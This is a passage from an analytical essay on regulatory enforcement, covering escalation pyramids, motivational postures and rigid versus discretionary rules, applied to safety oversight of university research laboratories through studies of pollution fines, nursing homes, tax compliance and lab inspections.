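Escalation does so well in the model because plants have different repair costs and the regulator cannot base fines on them. A plant that can fix its problem cheaply does so while its fines are still low. One with an expensive problem waits until it becomes a high priority violator, when the larger fines make the repair worth paying for. If the regulator fined every plant the same amount, that fine would have to be much larger to get the second plant to make the repair. A safety officer who does not know how much time and money a laboratory would need for a new procedure has a similar problem.

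The effect of escalation depends heavily on how much plants' costs differ. In the working paper, when Blundell and colleagues assumed that all plants had the same costs, removing escalation increased the damage by only about 21 percent. They also removed the separate cost of high priority status in these simulations, so the large figures reflect the loss of the stigma attached to that status as well as the change in fines. No agency has tested these results by removing escalation.

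In another simulation in the working paper, doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced the damage by less than 3 percent, so a steeper pyramid was hardly better than the existing one. In a third, each violating plant paid a fine equal to the extra harm its pollution did. Damage was 13 percent lower than under the actual system, but fines were about 180 times as high. If imposing fines were no burden to the regulator, escalation would be the worse policy. Its advantage is that it works even when the regulator can't or won't fine very much, as is true of most university safety offices.

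The study supports Scholz's side of the theory more than Braithwaite's. Its model assumes that plants respond only to costs, and its data record inspections and fines but not whether an inspector first tried to persuade a manager to comply. As Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) points out, not every regulator that escalates is applying the theory of Ayres and Braithwaite.

### How often do inspectors escalate?

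The EPA uses written criteria to decide when a plant moves to high priority status, and the plant cannot leave that status until it has resolved all its violations. The procedure therefore includes both escalation and forgiveness, although the criteria leave officials some discretion and practice varies by state and region. Escalation seems to be much rarer where it depends more on how officials handle a case.

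Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, studied the enforcement of competition and consumer law in Australia. They asked firms how the regulator had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation and how the firms had reacted in turn. They used the answers to test two versions of the theory, a tit-for-tat version and one that draws on restorative justice, an approach in which an offender discusses the harm with those affected and tries to repair it.

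Nielsen and Parker found little tit-for-tat enforcement. Where it occurred, they found a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but none that it improved their attitudes. Their evidence on the restorative version was clearer, and showed better attitudes but no change in behaviour. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted one strategy to improve both, but neither version did so in this study.

The study relied on firms' perceptions, so it may have missed escalation that a firm did not notice or regarded as routine. But escalation that a firm doesn't notice can hardly influence it, which makes perceptions reasonable to measure when testing this theory.

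A survey of 999 large Australian firms in 2004 and 2005 gives a more favourable picture of what happens when the theory's conditions hold. Parker and Nielsen asked the firms about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces the country's competition law. Firms that saw the commission as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair had better compliance management and better attitudes. But only a minority saw it that way, and well-run firms with nothing to fear may be more inclined to call a regulator fair.

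These results suggest that the theory fails in practice at least partly because regulators do not carry it out. This is only a partial defence of the theory. If a national regulator with its own investigators and access to the courts seldom manages to respond to each firm's conduct in a way the firm can recognize, a safety office with a few inspectors and no sanctions of its own will probably find it even harder.

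### Objections to the pyramid

Gradual escalation is hard to carry out, yet the pyramid became the most famous part of the theory. In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) argues that inspectors liked it because it gave them a theoretical justification for the professional autonomy they wanted. Scholars liked it because it promised practical improvements at a time when the political fashion was to treat business regulation as a technical matter. As a result, he argues, the literature neglected Ayres and Braithwaite's central questions about how to govern a capitalist economy.

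The theory may be correct even if it is popular for bad reasons, and the trial in Gujarat gives some independent support for trusting inspectors' judgement. But that trial concerned which plants to visit, and did not test whether inspectors are good at deciding when to forgive and when to punish, which is the discretion the pyramid gives them. Mascini's suspicion also fits the finding that tit-for-tat is rare, since an inspector who dislikes confrontation can cite the theory to justify persuasion and never escalate to punishment.

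A different objection concerns laws that the people subject to them do not respect. Parker (2006), in *The "Compliance" Trap*, studied the enforcement of Australia's cartel law. She accepts that a threat of punishment alone often fails to produce any commitment to the law, and that a skilful regulator can do better by also telling the firm that what it did was wrong and that it should put it right. But many people in Australian business and politics did not regard cartels as a serious wrong, so a firm would hear this message as an unfair attempt to stigmatize it, and its long-term compliance would be likely to suffer. Large firms may also lobby politicians to weaken the regulator. In what Parker calls the compliance trap, most regulators will avoid such a fight by enforcing the law softly, and therefore ineffectively.

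*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) similarly hypothesizes that the chance of escalation succeeding depends on how well the regulator can bring the law into line with local morality. People have to support what the law requires, accept the authority of whoever made it, and agree with how it assigns blame. Inspectors therefore have to understand the community they regulate as well as the rules.

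Parker's argument does not refute responsive regulation, since a regulator who gives up on moral messages has only threats left, and she thinks those often fail too. But it implies that the regulator may have to win an argument about a rule before enforcing it. Laboratories have many rules that could prompt such an argument. Few chemists would deny that letting a student get burned is wrong, but many would take offence at moral disapproval over a missing sign. An office that escalates over both in the same tone risks losing its authority on student injuries.

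The legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black raised another difficulty in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). They argued that where a violation could lead to a catastrophe, a regulator should not climb the pyramid one step at a time, and may have to start well above the base. Tit-for-tat responds only after a first violation, which is tolerable for a late report but not for the release of a dangerous pathogen. Braithwaite's presumption in favour of dialogue leaves room for such exceptions. The EPA's rules work in roughly this way, since some violations, such as building a major source of pollution without the required permit, make a plant a high priority violator at once, whatever its record.

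This exception is sensible, but it weakens the theory's practical advice. Someone has to decide in advance which violations are too dangerous for persuasion, and the theory includes no method for doing so. The decision is hardest in new research, where the people who best understand the danger are often the scientists under inspection.

Finally, a mild penalty can make conduct worse. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals rose, eventually to about twice the earlier level, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had previously felt an obligation to the teachers who had to wait for them, and that the fine let them pay for being late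 without feeling guilty.

This is awkward for a theory that puts small sanctions in the middle of its pyramid. A PI with a large grant might treat a modest charge for overdue safety training as a cost of doing research, and stop being embarrassed about it. Defenders of the pyramid can reply that the day-care fine was fixed, so parents paid the same amount each time however often they were late, and that a penalty that rises with repetition and ends in exclusion is harder to mistake for a price. The reply is plausible, but the pollution study cannot confirm it, because Blundell and colleagues model every fine as a price from the start and so cannot detect a loss of conscience.

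## How regulated professionals position themselves toward authority

A sanction's effect depends partly on what its recipient thinks of the authority imposing it. The psychologist Valerie Braithwaite, who worked with John Braithwaite on his nursing home research, uses the term "motivational posture" for the set of beliefs and attitudes that sums up how someone feels about an authority and how much distance they want to keep from it. In her chapter of *Regulatory Theory* (2017), she divides this distance into liking and deference. These can vary separately, so a chemist who likes the safety officer may still ignore her advice.

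### Five postures

The five postures are commitment, capitulation, resistance, disengagement and game-playing. *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), by John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, explains them by imagining a regulator who wants a nursing home to jump over a bar. A committed manager jumps as high as possible, while one who capitulates just clears the bar. A resister protests that the bar is in the wrong place. Someone who has disengaged takes no notice of it, and a game player produces legal advice that it is half a metre lower. Suppose instead that a university tells a PI to label containers of chemical waste:

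| Posture | How the PI might react | Response that the theory implies |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Labels the waste and looks for ways to produce less of it | Praise and support |
| Capitulation | Labels it when an inspection is due | Clear instructions and repeat visits |
| Resistance | Argues that the rule is pointless or the inspector unfair | A fair hearing, with concessions where the PI is right |
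| Disengagement | Leaves the email unread | A credible threat to stop the work |
| Game-playing | Finds a definition of "waste" that excludes the containers | Firm enforcement, and debate about what the rule is for |

A manager who capitulates may stop complying once the inspector leaves, so compliance rises and falls with the inspection schedule. *Regulating Aged Care* describes capitulation and game-playing as ritualistic because they let people meet a requirement without caring about its purpose.

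Valerie Braithwaite derived the postures from surveys. In 1984 Kagan and Scholz had sorted firms that break rules into calculators who cheat when it pays, citizens who object on principle, and organizations too incompetent to comply. In *Defiance in Taxation and Governance*, Valerie Braithwaite (2009) recounts how she and her colleagues tested this scheme in Australian nursing homes. They found that inspectors placed each home somewhere between a bad apple and a good one instead of using these categories, and did not try to separate greed from incompetence. The nursing directors who ran the homes cared mostly about how the inspectors treated them.

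The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which of the nursing home directors' answers tended to go together. The answers fell into four groups. One, which Valerie Braithwaite called resistance, consisted of complaints that the inspectors were oppressive, unhelpful and unforgiving. She added a fifth group, game-playing, when she extended the research to taxpayers, some of whom had advisers who specialized in loopholes.

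Directors could hold several postures at once, so the postures are not personality types. *Regulating Aged Care* gives the example of a nurse under police investigation for abuse. She insists that nobody is gentler with patients than she is, resents the interrogation, looks for ways to discredit the complainant, thinks about leaving the profession, and would probably accept a deal.

A posture also differs from behaviour. A director may resent a rule but obey it to avoid trouble, and a disaster can still happen under a committed director. But in the nursing home data, commitment and capitulation were associated with better compliance, and resistance and disengagement with worse.

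### From nursing homes to taxpayers

The theory had a much larger test in 1998, when the Australian Taxation Office adopted a version of responsive regulation called the Compliance Model. Its pyramid had education and dialogue at the base and prosecution and prison near the top. As Valerie Braithwaite (2007) explains in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, officers had to consider how serious the offence was and whether the offender was self-critical and ready to make amends.

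Some officers found this confusing. They visited used-car dealers, supposedly to check registration details and build a good relationship, but the dealers knew the government already had those details. When the office then acted on suspicions from the visits, it gave the dealers a reason to distrust the next friendly visitor. A safety officer who offers a PI informal advice and then writes up what she saw runs the same risk.

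*Taxation Threat, Motivational Postures, and Responsive Regulation* (Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart, 2007) compared 3,253 randomly selected taxpayers with 2,292 who were in conflict with the tax office after joining mass-marketed avoidance schemes. The taxpayers in conflict felt more oppressed and were more intent on taking control, but they also thought more in moral terms. The two groups may have differed before the dispute began, so the comparison does not prove that enforcement caused these reactions. Still, it suggests that a PI's anger at an inspection is poor evidence that the PI has no conscience.

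### Why sanctions fail with people who have disengaged

Resistance and disengagement both went with poor compliance, but homes with resistant directors tended to improve if the directors saw the inspectors as cooperative and the inspectors judged intervention unnecessary. Homes with disengaged directors got worse whatever the inspectors did. The improvement in the resistant directors' homes may partly reflect the inspectors' good judgement, since they may have left alone the homes that were going to improve anyway.

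Still, the difference plausibly arises because a resister objects to how an authority uses its power, which the authority can change. *Regulating Aged Care* reports that nursing home managers who won some arguments with inspectors became more willing to give way on others. A resister may dispute even a sanction and then accept the result if the hearing was fair, but is less likely to cooperate if the inspector seems merely coercive.

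Someone who has disengaged rejects the authority's claim to be involved at all. Fair treatment and trust improved later compliance among resistant people but not among disengaged people, and deterrence was also least effective with the disengaged. A warning letter will hardly persuade or frighten someone who does not care what the sender thinks. This may help explain why Braithwaite and Makkai found so little connection between executives' fear of sanctions and their nursing homes' compliance, although they did not analyse postures.

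*Regulating Aged Care* argues that as a threat grows, some people's defiance at first grows faster than their fear, so they comply less, until the threat becomes so large that they give up resisting. In Valerie Braithwaite's data, disengaged people did respond to a regulator with an "aura of power", meaning one they believed was able and willing to shut them down, but they were less likely than others to see a regulator that way.

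If this is right, the middle steps of an enforcement pyramid have little effect on people who have disengaged. But an enforcer rarely knows someone's posture in advance, so Valerie Braithwaite still defends starting at the bottom.

Removal, the top sanction, was practical for disengaged matrons in nursing homes. Many of them ran small homes in England and Australia in the 1980s, and most eventually lost their jobs under pressure from regulators, owners and staff who were tired of covering for them. *Regulating Aged Care* recommends a different approach for disengaged nurse aides in the United States, because no regulator can remove a whole workforce. It attributes their disengagement to poverty, racism and exclusion, and proposes giving them a voice and a career path. Neither remedy suits a tenured professor, who is hard to remove and already has a strong voice.

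### What is known about doctors

The nursing directors were professionals, but few had the autonomy of a surgeon or a professor. The evidence on doctors is less direct. Between 1989 and 1992, while New York was reporting hospitals' death rates for heart surgery, the rate adjusted for how ill the patients were fell by 41 percent. Surgeons resented the reports, and few cardiologists discussed them with patients. *Regulating Aged Care* interprets the surgeons' anger as resistance. The surgeons cared what their colleagues thought, so a bad report could still prompt them to improve.

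This interpretation is reasonable, but it infers a posture from behaviour. Death rates were also falling elsewhere, by one measure 19 percent nationally compared with 33 percent in New York. In Pennsylvania, which had a similar scheme, two-thirds of heart surgeons reported becoming less willing to operate on high-risk patients, which is closer to game-playing.

*The importance of motivational postures to mental health regulators*, an article on mental health law in the Australian state of Victoria, found signs of commitment, resistance and disengagement among mental health staff. It found no research that had explicitly used the motivational postures framework to study them. Britain's Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professions, also reports large gaps in knowledge about how regulation affects individual professionals. The nearest evidence on scientists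 comes from inspection records.

### Rank, funding and laboratory violations

Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022), in *Rank Has Its Privileges*, studied 236 laboratories in nine departments of a large American research university, 182 run by tenured principal investigators and 54 by untenured ones. Inspectors visited twice a year and recorded 5,057 violations between 2006 and 2010, ranging from untidiness to faulty fume hoods and missing safety glasses. Each laboratory had the same inspection team throughout, and every team used the same form, so a change of inspector cannot explain a change in a laboratory's record.

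Basbug and colleagues expected PIs with more status and power to have more violations. They relied on psychological experiments in which powerful people concentrated on their own goals and ignored information that seemed irrelevant to them. They used tenure as their measure of status and research funding as their measure of power. Their main estimates of the number of extra violations were:

| Comparison | Tenure | Funding, per log unit | Laboratories |
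|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure alone | 2.28 | not included | 236 |
| With controls | 2.92 | not included | 170 |
| With controls and funding | −0.82 (not significant) | 0.66 | 153 |
| Each laboratory with itself over time | not included | 0.80 (marginally significant) | 181 |

Tenured PIs had about 2.9 more violations than untenured ones, a large difference given the average of 6.6. This estimate controls for factors including the PI's age, sex, race, years at the university and publications, as well as the laboratory's size and department. The difference disappears when the model also controls for funding. Tenured PIs usually had more funding, which may explain the difference in the earlier estimates.

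Tenure may still have an effect of its own. The last estimate for tenure is so imprecise that its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 5.7 fewer violations to 4.0 more. Basbug and colleagues nevertheless count their hypothesis about tenure as confirmed, based on the model without funding.

The association with funding is more robust but modest. The model uses the natural logarithm of funding, so doubling a PI's funds is associated with about 0.46 more violations (0.66 × ln 2), and a tenfold increase with about 1.5 more.

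Basbug and colleagues also examined whether a laboratory's record gets worse as its own funding grows. This comparison rules out fixed differences between laboratories, such as a PI's temperament. The estimate was 0.80, or 0.82 after allowing for publications, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level. They call this hypothesis confirmed too, which somewhat overstates the evidence. When they grouped funding into brackets, they found clearer evidence at the top. Laboratories had about 5.6 more violations in years when their funding was in the top 5 percent than in years when it was below the median, though that result depends on the laboratories that moved between brackets.

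Richer laboratories may also have more equipment and chemicals to inspect, and therefore more that can fail. The models control for publications and staff numbers, which addresses part of this problem, but they do not count fume hoods or chemicals. They also do not track whether the PI fixed individual violations.

### Are these scientists disengaged?

Basbug and colleagues describe three forms of "disengagement" among high-status PIs. Some denied that the rules were relevant, some disputed that a problem was real, and others delegated the repairs to students or staff without supervising them. They report that the PIs who persistently ignored reports were a small part of the faculty. Their account of the PIs' reactions relies on 105 interviews with the university's safety staff, so it gives only one side, and they did not measure motivational postures.

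Their use of "disengagement" is broader than Valerie Braithwaite's. Denial comes closest to her meaning. One principal investigator, for example, received the same findings for several years and later said he had not thought they were important. Her account of motives also fits, since in *Regulatory Theory* she attributes disengagement to a strong desire for status combined with a weak sense of moral obligation.

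Disputing a finding is closer to resistance than to disengagement. One PI answered an inspection with a long, hostile email insisting that his laboratory had no such problems. He had evidently read the report and cared enough to reply. A PI who delegates a repair to a student could be capitulating, if the student does the repair. A PI who is too busy to read inspection reports might not reject the safety office's authority. In the nursing home surveys, by contrast, disengaged directors distrusted the inspectors and rejected some of the wider aims of their own profession.

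Some PIs could be persuaded once someone had their attention, which also counts against disengagement. When the department's safety committee pressured the PI who had ignored his findings for years, he began to ask questions, and the staff's explanations brought him closer to caring, although his laboratory still needed prodding. Another scientist, a department head, kept failing to take his annual online training until a safety coordinator sat beside him for two hours while he completed it and commented on the procedures. He learned some things about chemical waste and suggested better ways of handling biological waste.

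PIs' responses to threats of closure are harder to interpret. After repeated failed inspections, the university sent PIs a third letter warning that it would close the laboratory and notify federal funders unless they fixed the problems. According to Basbug and colleagues, this letter always worked, and the university had never closed a laboratory over safety violations. A disengaged PI might well give in to a threat this large, but so would a resister or a PI who had been calculating how much neglect the university would tolerate.

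To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask PIs what they think of the safety office and compare their answers with their inspection records. They would also need to distinguish serious violations from trivial ones, because an untidy bench and a faulty fume hood count equally in the totals, and PIs may sometimes be right to dismiss a finding as unimportant.

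## Rigid rules and the ways researchers get around them

Scientists who dismiss an inspector's finding as having little to do with safety are sometimes right. In *Going by the Book* (1982), the political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued that even good rules produce foolish results in some of the places they cover. They warned that inspectors who enforce such rules to the letter provoke resentment, get minimal compliance and stop hearing about problems.

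### Good rules in the wrong place

Bardach and Kagan call a requirement unreasonable if complying with it would not bring the intended benefit, would clearly cost more than the benefit is worth, or would cost far more than another way of achieving the same benefit. A rule can be unreasonable in general because its total costs exceed its total benefits, but even a worthwhile rule is unreasonable when an inspector applies it where it does no good.

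Suppose a rule costs each of 100 laboratories $1,000 and prevents $20,000 of harm in each of ten of them. The rule costs $100,000 and prevents $200,000 of harm, so it is a good rule. But the other 90 laboratories have paid $1,000 each without benefiting, and the people in them may know it.

Bardach and Kagan's main example is an aluminum company whose safety program even a union safety officer respected. An OSHA inspector found that the lunchrooms in one of its smelters had no rear exits, which the rules required in public gathering places. OSHA worried that molten metal could spill into a side corridor, start a fire and trap the workers. The company's safety director replied that the walls were cinder block, that only the wooden door could burn, and that no such accident had happened in 15 years. New exits would cost $6,000 for each of ten lunchrooms, and he wanted to spend the money on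 more serious hazards.

This company received about 225 citations a year but paid only $25,000 in fines over seven years, roughly $16 per citation, so the fines can hardly have been what bothered him. Bardach and Kagan thought most complaints about regulation were about particular costs and aggravations like these, and had almost nothing to do with its total cost to the economy.

Bardach and Kagan did not investigate the details of the director's story, but they wrote a reply for OSHA based on interviews with officials. In this reply, OSHA argued that it covered almost five million workplaces and that no manual could fit them all. A company with equally good protection could apply for an exemption, but inspectors could not grant one on the spot, because managers might manipulate, bribe or intimidate them, and not all 3,000 inspectors had the training or character for that power. If the system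 had to err, it should err on the side of safety. Bardach and Kagan thought both sides were right.

### From a citation to a hidden risk

An unreasonable citation can do harm long after the inspection. The people who receive it conclude that the inspector does not understand their work. They do whatever will satisfy the inspector, and the next time they have a problem, they fix it themselves instead of asking for advice. The hazard remains, but the safety office sees a clean record and turns its attention elsewhere.

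Inspectors can make this worse by concentrating on what is easy to check, a tendency noted in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a review of research on regulation. They can spot a missing sign much faster than they can learn how carefully someone handles a toxic liquid. A clean record can also mislead them. According to the review, OSHA began choosing sites to inspect by their reported injury rates in 1999, which led it to overlook firms that broke the rules but reported their injuries inaccurately or had not yet had an accident.

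Gillum and Vogel found a similar problem in biosafety. Reviewers far from the laboratory rely on standard reports and checklists, which often miss researchers' workarounds. Institutions choose the precautions they can best defend to a reviewer, which may not be the ones that suit the risk. Much of the danger arises between reviews, when researchers scale up an experiment or new people take it over.

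The same review of regulation also cites interviews in which managers at electroplating and chemical firms did not complain that inspectors were unreasonable. Bardach and Kagan themselves conceded that horror stories may not represent what agencies usually do.

### Seventeen months in a bioscience laboratory

*Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) describes what scientists do with safety rules when no inspector is present. Evans spent 17 months observing a 41-member laboratory that studied blood diseases and cancer at an American university. She followed people at work as a newcomer would, and interviewed 30 of them. She and Silbey identified 230 events involving safety and, from these, 33 recurring practices.

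The scientists worried about four things: harm to their bodies, harm to the surroundings, contamination of their experiments, and loss of trust among colleagues. Safety law mainly addresses the first two. How strictly the scientists behaved depended on how many of the four they thought were at risk:

| What the scientists did | Number of practices | Threats they recognized | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
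| Always followed a legal or local rule | 15 | All four | Signing the log for radioactive materials |
| Followed a legal rule case by case | 6 | One to three, usually only the body | Wearing a lab coat |
| Relied on skill where no specific rule existed | 9 | Two or three | Opening and closing tubes quickly to limit fumes |
| Complied for inspections | 3 | One | Clearing high shelves |

The scientists themselves enforced the rules in the first group. When a postdoctoral researcher found a radioactive spill in an oven he shared with colleagues, he checked the log and saw that nobody had signed it. He emailed the whole laboratory and threatened to raise the matter at the next day's meeting. Some colleagues began wearing radiation badges for work that did not normally require them. The person responsible came forward and received a lecture and retraining. The law requires the log so that outsiders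 can trace radioactive material, but the scientists used it to hold one another to account.

The scientists also wrote their own rules. Anyone who wanted to work with a virus that could infect human cells first had to see one of two named colleagues, and people treated this as binding. Evans and Silbey say that scientists created such rules where experiments and trust were at risk and no regulation applied. However, the firmest local rules in Evans and Silbey's catalogue cover work that also threatened bodies and the surroundings. Where fewer things were at risk, the scientists relied on technique and habit.

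Researchers sometimes broke a rule because they could not sensibly follow it. One scientist pointed out that he was supposed to wear gloves while carrying cells, but the university banned gloves in the elevator he had to take. The laboratory's only chemical exhaust hood was also used to store hazardous waste, which made working in it impractical and even dangerous. So a technician who had to add a toxic solvent to dozens of tubes did the first step in the hood and the next at her bench. She and a senior colleague judged that the solvent was less harmful once diluted.

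At other times researchers could follow the rule but found it embarrassing. When safety staff came to clean up a spill, work usually stopped and everyone learned who had caused it, so laboratory members often cleaned up spills themselves without calling the safety staff. The safety office then cannot see that the same procedure keeps causing spills, which is the loss of information that Bardach and Kagan feared.

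A few rules mattered only when an inspector was coming. Fire law required 18 inches of clear space below the ceiling, and before inspections a senior scientist walked around with a marked stick to check the shelves. Boxes also disappeared from the corridor before inspections and gradually came back afterward. The scientist suggested inspecting every three or six months instead of once a year so that people would tidy up more often.

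Evans and Silbey's study is better at explaining which rules scientists follow than at showing whether their choices are safe. They studied only one laboratory, did not compare accident rates, and relied on the scientists' own views of what was at risk. People who have stopped wearing lab coats have a reason to say that little is at stake, so some of these views may be justifications after the fact.

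### Paperwork and avoidance

Saving time is another, simpler motive for avoiding rules. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of universities and federal agencies that tries to reduce research paperwork, has surveyed scientists with federal grants three times. Masucci (2025), in *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*, reports that in the latest survey, from 2018, administrative requirements took up 44.3 percent of their research time, or about 12 hours a week, up from 42.3 percent earlier. Scientists who worked with people or animals had heavier workloads, and animal review was the area they most wanted to change.

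Safety and ethics review accounts for only part of this time, because the figure covers every administrative task on a federal grant, including finances and personnel. According to Licitra, in *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*, the survey covered more than 11,000 researchers, and the Partnership found that the burden came from the requirements of many agencies and offices rather than from a few especially onerous tasks. The researchers estimated their own hours. Time spent on paperwork is not necessarily wasted, since rewriting an animal protocol may spare the animals pain.

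Gillum and Vogel give no comparable figures for biosafety, but they describe what takes up the time. Several bodies may review the same project under different assumptions, and one may reject what another has approved. Biosafety staff must use judgment because the policies are ambiguous, but officials may later judge them by a stricter reading. Gillum calls this underlying difficulty the compliance-discretion paradox. These complaints are more credible because they come from people who enforce rules as well as from those who must follow them, although biosafety staff would gain authority from the reforms that Gillum and Vogel propose.

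Busy researchers can save time by handing compliance to someone junior, as some PIs did with repairs in the study by Basbug and colleagues. Researchers can also describe a project to fit a reviewer's categories. Gillum and Vogel report that this happens even where the categories don't capture the actual risk.

A scientist might go further and choose an experiment that no committee has to review. This is hard to measure because the committee never hears of the experiment. Pollution reporting has a similar gap. American firms must report releases of a toxic chemical only if they use more than a certain amount of it, so a firm that falls below the threshold drops out of the public inventory and can appear to have stopped releasing the chemical. A committee that reviews only certain kinds of work may likewise mistake a change in design for a reduction in risk.

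### The case for strict rules

As a remedy, Bardach and Kagan proposed giving officials more discretion. Inspectors could overlook some violations, accept other ways of reaching a rule's goal, and in some areas act as "consultants" instead of "cops". Texas Tech's safety staff already saw themselves as consultants, but departments often ignored them.

Discretion also invites favoritism. In *The Regulatory Craft* (2000), Malcolm Sparrow points out that inspectors work mostly alone or in pairs, out of their supervisors' sight, and have never enforced the law uniformly. Sometimes they ignore a violation because the law is silly, and sometimes because the offender is a friend or has political connections. In a university, the well-connected offender is likely to be a successful professor. Basbug and colleagues found more violations in better-funded laboratories, so a safety officer who defers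 to important scientists may be most lenient where the problems are worst.

Flexible enforcement can become no enforcement. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* describes political scientist Kathryn Harrison's comparison of pulp and paper mills in Canada, where officials negotiated with each mill, and in the United States, where officials were stricter. The Canadian mills were 17 to 29 percent less compliant. Canadian officials had spent much of their effort renegotiating deadlines and lowering standards. The two countries differ in other ways, so enforcement style may not explain the whole gap, but the result casts doubt on the idea that flexibility reliably wins cooperation.

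Coglianese (2024), in *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism*, questions whether most businesses will comply willingly if officials deal with a few bad actors. Advocates of flexibility often make that assumption about people in general. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the Texas Law Review, suggests that many more people may resist when violations are hard to detect and compliance is especially costly. Both conditions are often present in laboratories.

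Junior staff have the most to lose from discretion, because their seniors usually exercise it. In the laboratory that Evans studied, experienced scientists wore coats only for work they considered dangerous, so wearing one warned others to keep away. Newcomers who wore one all the time met with sarcasm, and a common joke was that "laboratory coats are for when you are cold". One doctoral student worried about becoming known for always asking for a coat and glasses, but she could not tell which precautions were excessive and which her colleagues were too lazy to take.

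A senior scientist ordered newcomers to put on coats in the cell culture room, but only when he noticed they weren't wearing them. Newcomers also depended on colleagues to teach them safe techniques, which did not always work. A postdoctoral researcher taught one technician to dissect mouse embryos in small droplets, which produces very little waste. The technician forgot the method, invented his own, and threw dishes full of bloody liquid into a sharps bin. Strict rules would not have taught him the technique, but a fixed rule about the bin is easier to remember and check.

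Strict rules also miss some hazards, so an inspector with a checklist might pass people who are working unsafely. Another scientist in the laboratory complained about colleagues who put on every required layer of clothing and then carried tubes of virus across the room to a shared centrifuge, where they could spill.

### When to bend a rule

In the earlier example of 100 laboratories, waiving the rule saves a laboratory $1,000 but risks $20,000 of harm if it is one of the ten dangerous ones. An exception therefore makes sense only if the chance that the laboratory is dangerous is below 5 percent. An inspector who knows nothing about the laboratory should put that chance at 10 percent and enforce the rule, but one who knows the laboratory well may have good reason to put it at 1 percent and waive the rule.

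If enforcing the rule would also cause resentment, and the safety office would lose $1,000 worth of cooperation and information as a result, the threshold rises to 10 percent. But leniency can also reduce cooperation, because careful firms may stop trying if they see lawbreakers go unpunished, as Gunningham (2015) notes in *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*.

Bardach and Kagan are therefore right when inspectors know the work well enough to tell a harmless violation from a dangerous one, but their critics are right when inspectors would have to rely on the word of a scientist who has something to gain. The inspectors in Gujarat had useful knowledge about which plants to visit, but a safety officer who sees a laboratory twice a year may know little about its experiments.

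Scientists often know more than the people who write the rules, but they do not bear all the risk. Suppose a precaution is worth taking when the chance of an accident exceeds 5 percent, but the PI would suffer only a tenth of the harm and a student would suffer the rest. A PI who cared only about personal losses would skip the precaution unless the chance exceeded 50 percent. This is a reason to keep fixed rules where the harm would fall on a student, a cleaner or a neighbor, and to give scientists more freedom where carelessness would ruin their own experiments. Evans and Silbey found that scientists were strict about contamination without any prompting.

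By this standard, a fixed rule requiring lab coats makes sense in rooms with dangerous materials. Experienced scientists would lose a way of warning one another, but they already used a door sign and a spoken announcement when working with the virus. A newcomer in a coat would also no longer stand out.

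## How one university's safety staff persuaded scientists and wrote a sanction ladder

A safety officer who bends a rule needs to know the laboratory well, but few officers do. From 2001 to 2007, Huising and Silbey worked with a team of ethnographers who watched one American research university, which they call Eastern, try to close this gap. Huising's study of safety staff is also set there. Eastern's staff worked at both ends of an enforcement pyramid. They found ways to persuade scientists and wrote a sanction ladder for those who would not listen, but the persuasion went better than the ladder.

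### An inspection and a deadline

Eastern had more than 500 laboratories. For about 50 years it had left their safety to separate groups of specialists, such as biosafety officers and health physicists, who oversaw the use of radioactive materials. Each group ran itself and accounted for its work in an annual report. The university had a clean environmental record.

In 1999 the EPA inspected Eastern for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations of federal laws on waste, air and water. Both the EPA and the university regarded all but one as minor. The EPA complained mainly that it could not tell who was responsible for what. One laboratory was a model of good practice, while another had never had an accident but could not show what it did to prevent one.

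The university settled by consent decree, a negotiated agreement that avoided a trial, and admitted no violation. It promised to design a safety management system for research laboratories and make it public. The EPA normally allows six to twelve months to comply with such a decree, but it gave the university five years. The arrangement resembles enforced self-regulation, since the university wrote its own rules under an outside agency's oversight.

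The new system made scientists and their departments responsible for compliance, and the specialists were supposed to step back and advise. Departments hired coordinators to inspect laboratories and help the scientists. The coordinators had usually worked in laboratories but had little training in specific hazards, and most specialists regarded them as unqualified intruders.

The written guidance did not help them much. It included the question of whether chemicals were stored appropriately when not in use, for example, but did not define "appropriately" or explain whether a bottle left out for five minutes was in use. A city inspector had recently emptied a building because its corridors were too cluttered, and anxious scientists wanted to know how much space they had to leave. When a coordinator asked a safety specialist for a number, the specialist replied that it depended on the corridor,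 the people who worked there and sometimes even the city block. The specialist may well have been right, but the coordinator still had no rule to give scientists.

### What may go down the drain

In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) call the coordinators' solution relational regulation, which means keeping practice close to the rules by working through the people and facilities on which compliance depends. They traced more than 30 compliance questions, including a researcher's question about what could go down a laboratory sink, and found four recurring practices.

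The coordinators began by comparing experiences, which Huising and Silbey call "narrating the gap" between the rules and what people did. A senior administrator had set up weekly meetings where the coordinators could complain about PIs in confidence. Within the first half hour of the first meeting, they were trading information instead, and they continued to do so for several years. They discovered that the specialists had given them conflicting advice about sinks. One coordinator had heard that the blood of certain species could go down the drain after being treated with bleach, but that bleach could not.

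The coordinators then asked anyone who might know the answer, whatever their job ("inquiring without constraint"). One coordinator's spouse told them that a 10 percent bleach solution was strong enough to decontaminate blood. Laboratories soaked blood for between one and 30 minutes, and the coordinators settled on 20 after more reading and more questions to the specialists. They were still unsure whether the bleach could go down the drain, because a university training course had taught them that even coffee was too acidic.

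Some scientists were unconcerned about what they poured down the drain because they believed a system in the basement purified it. One coordinator called this "alchemy in the basement". Another used a contact in the facilities department to find out whether it was true.

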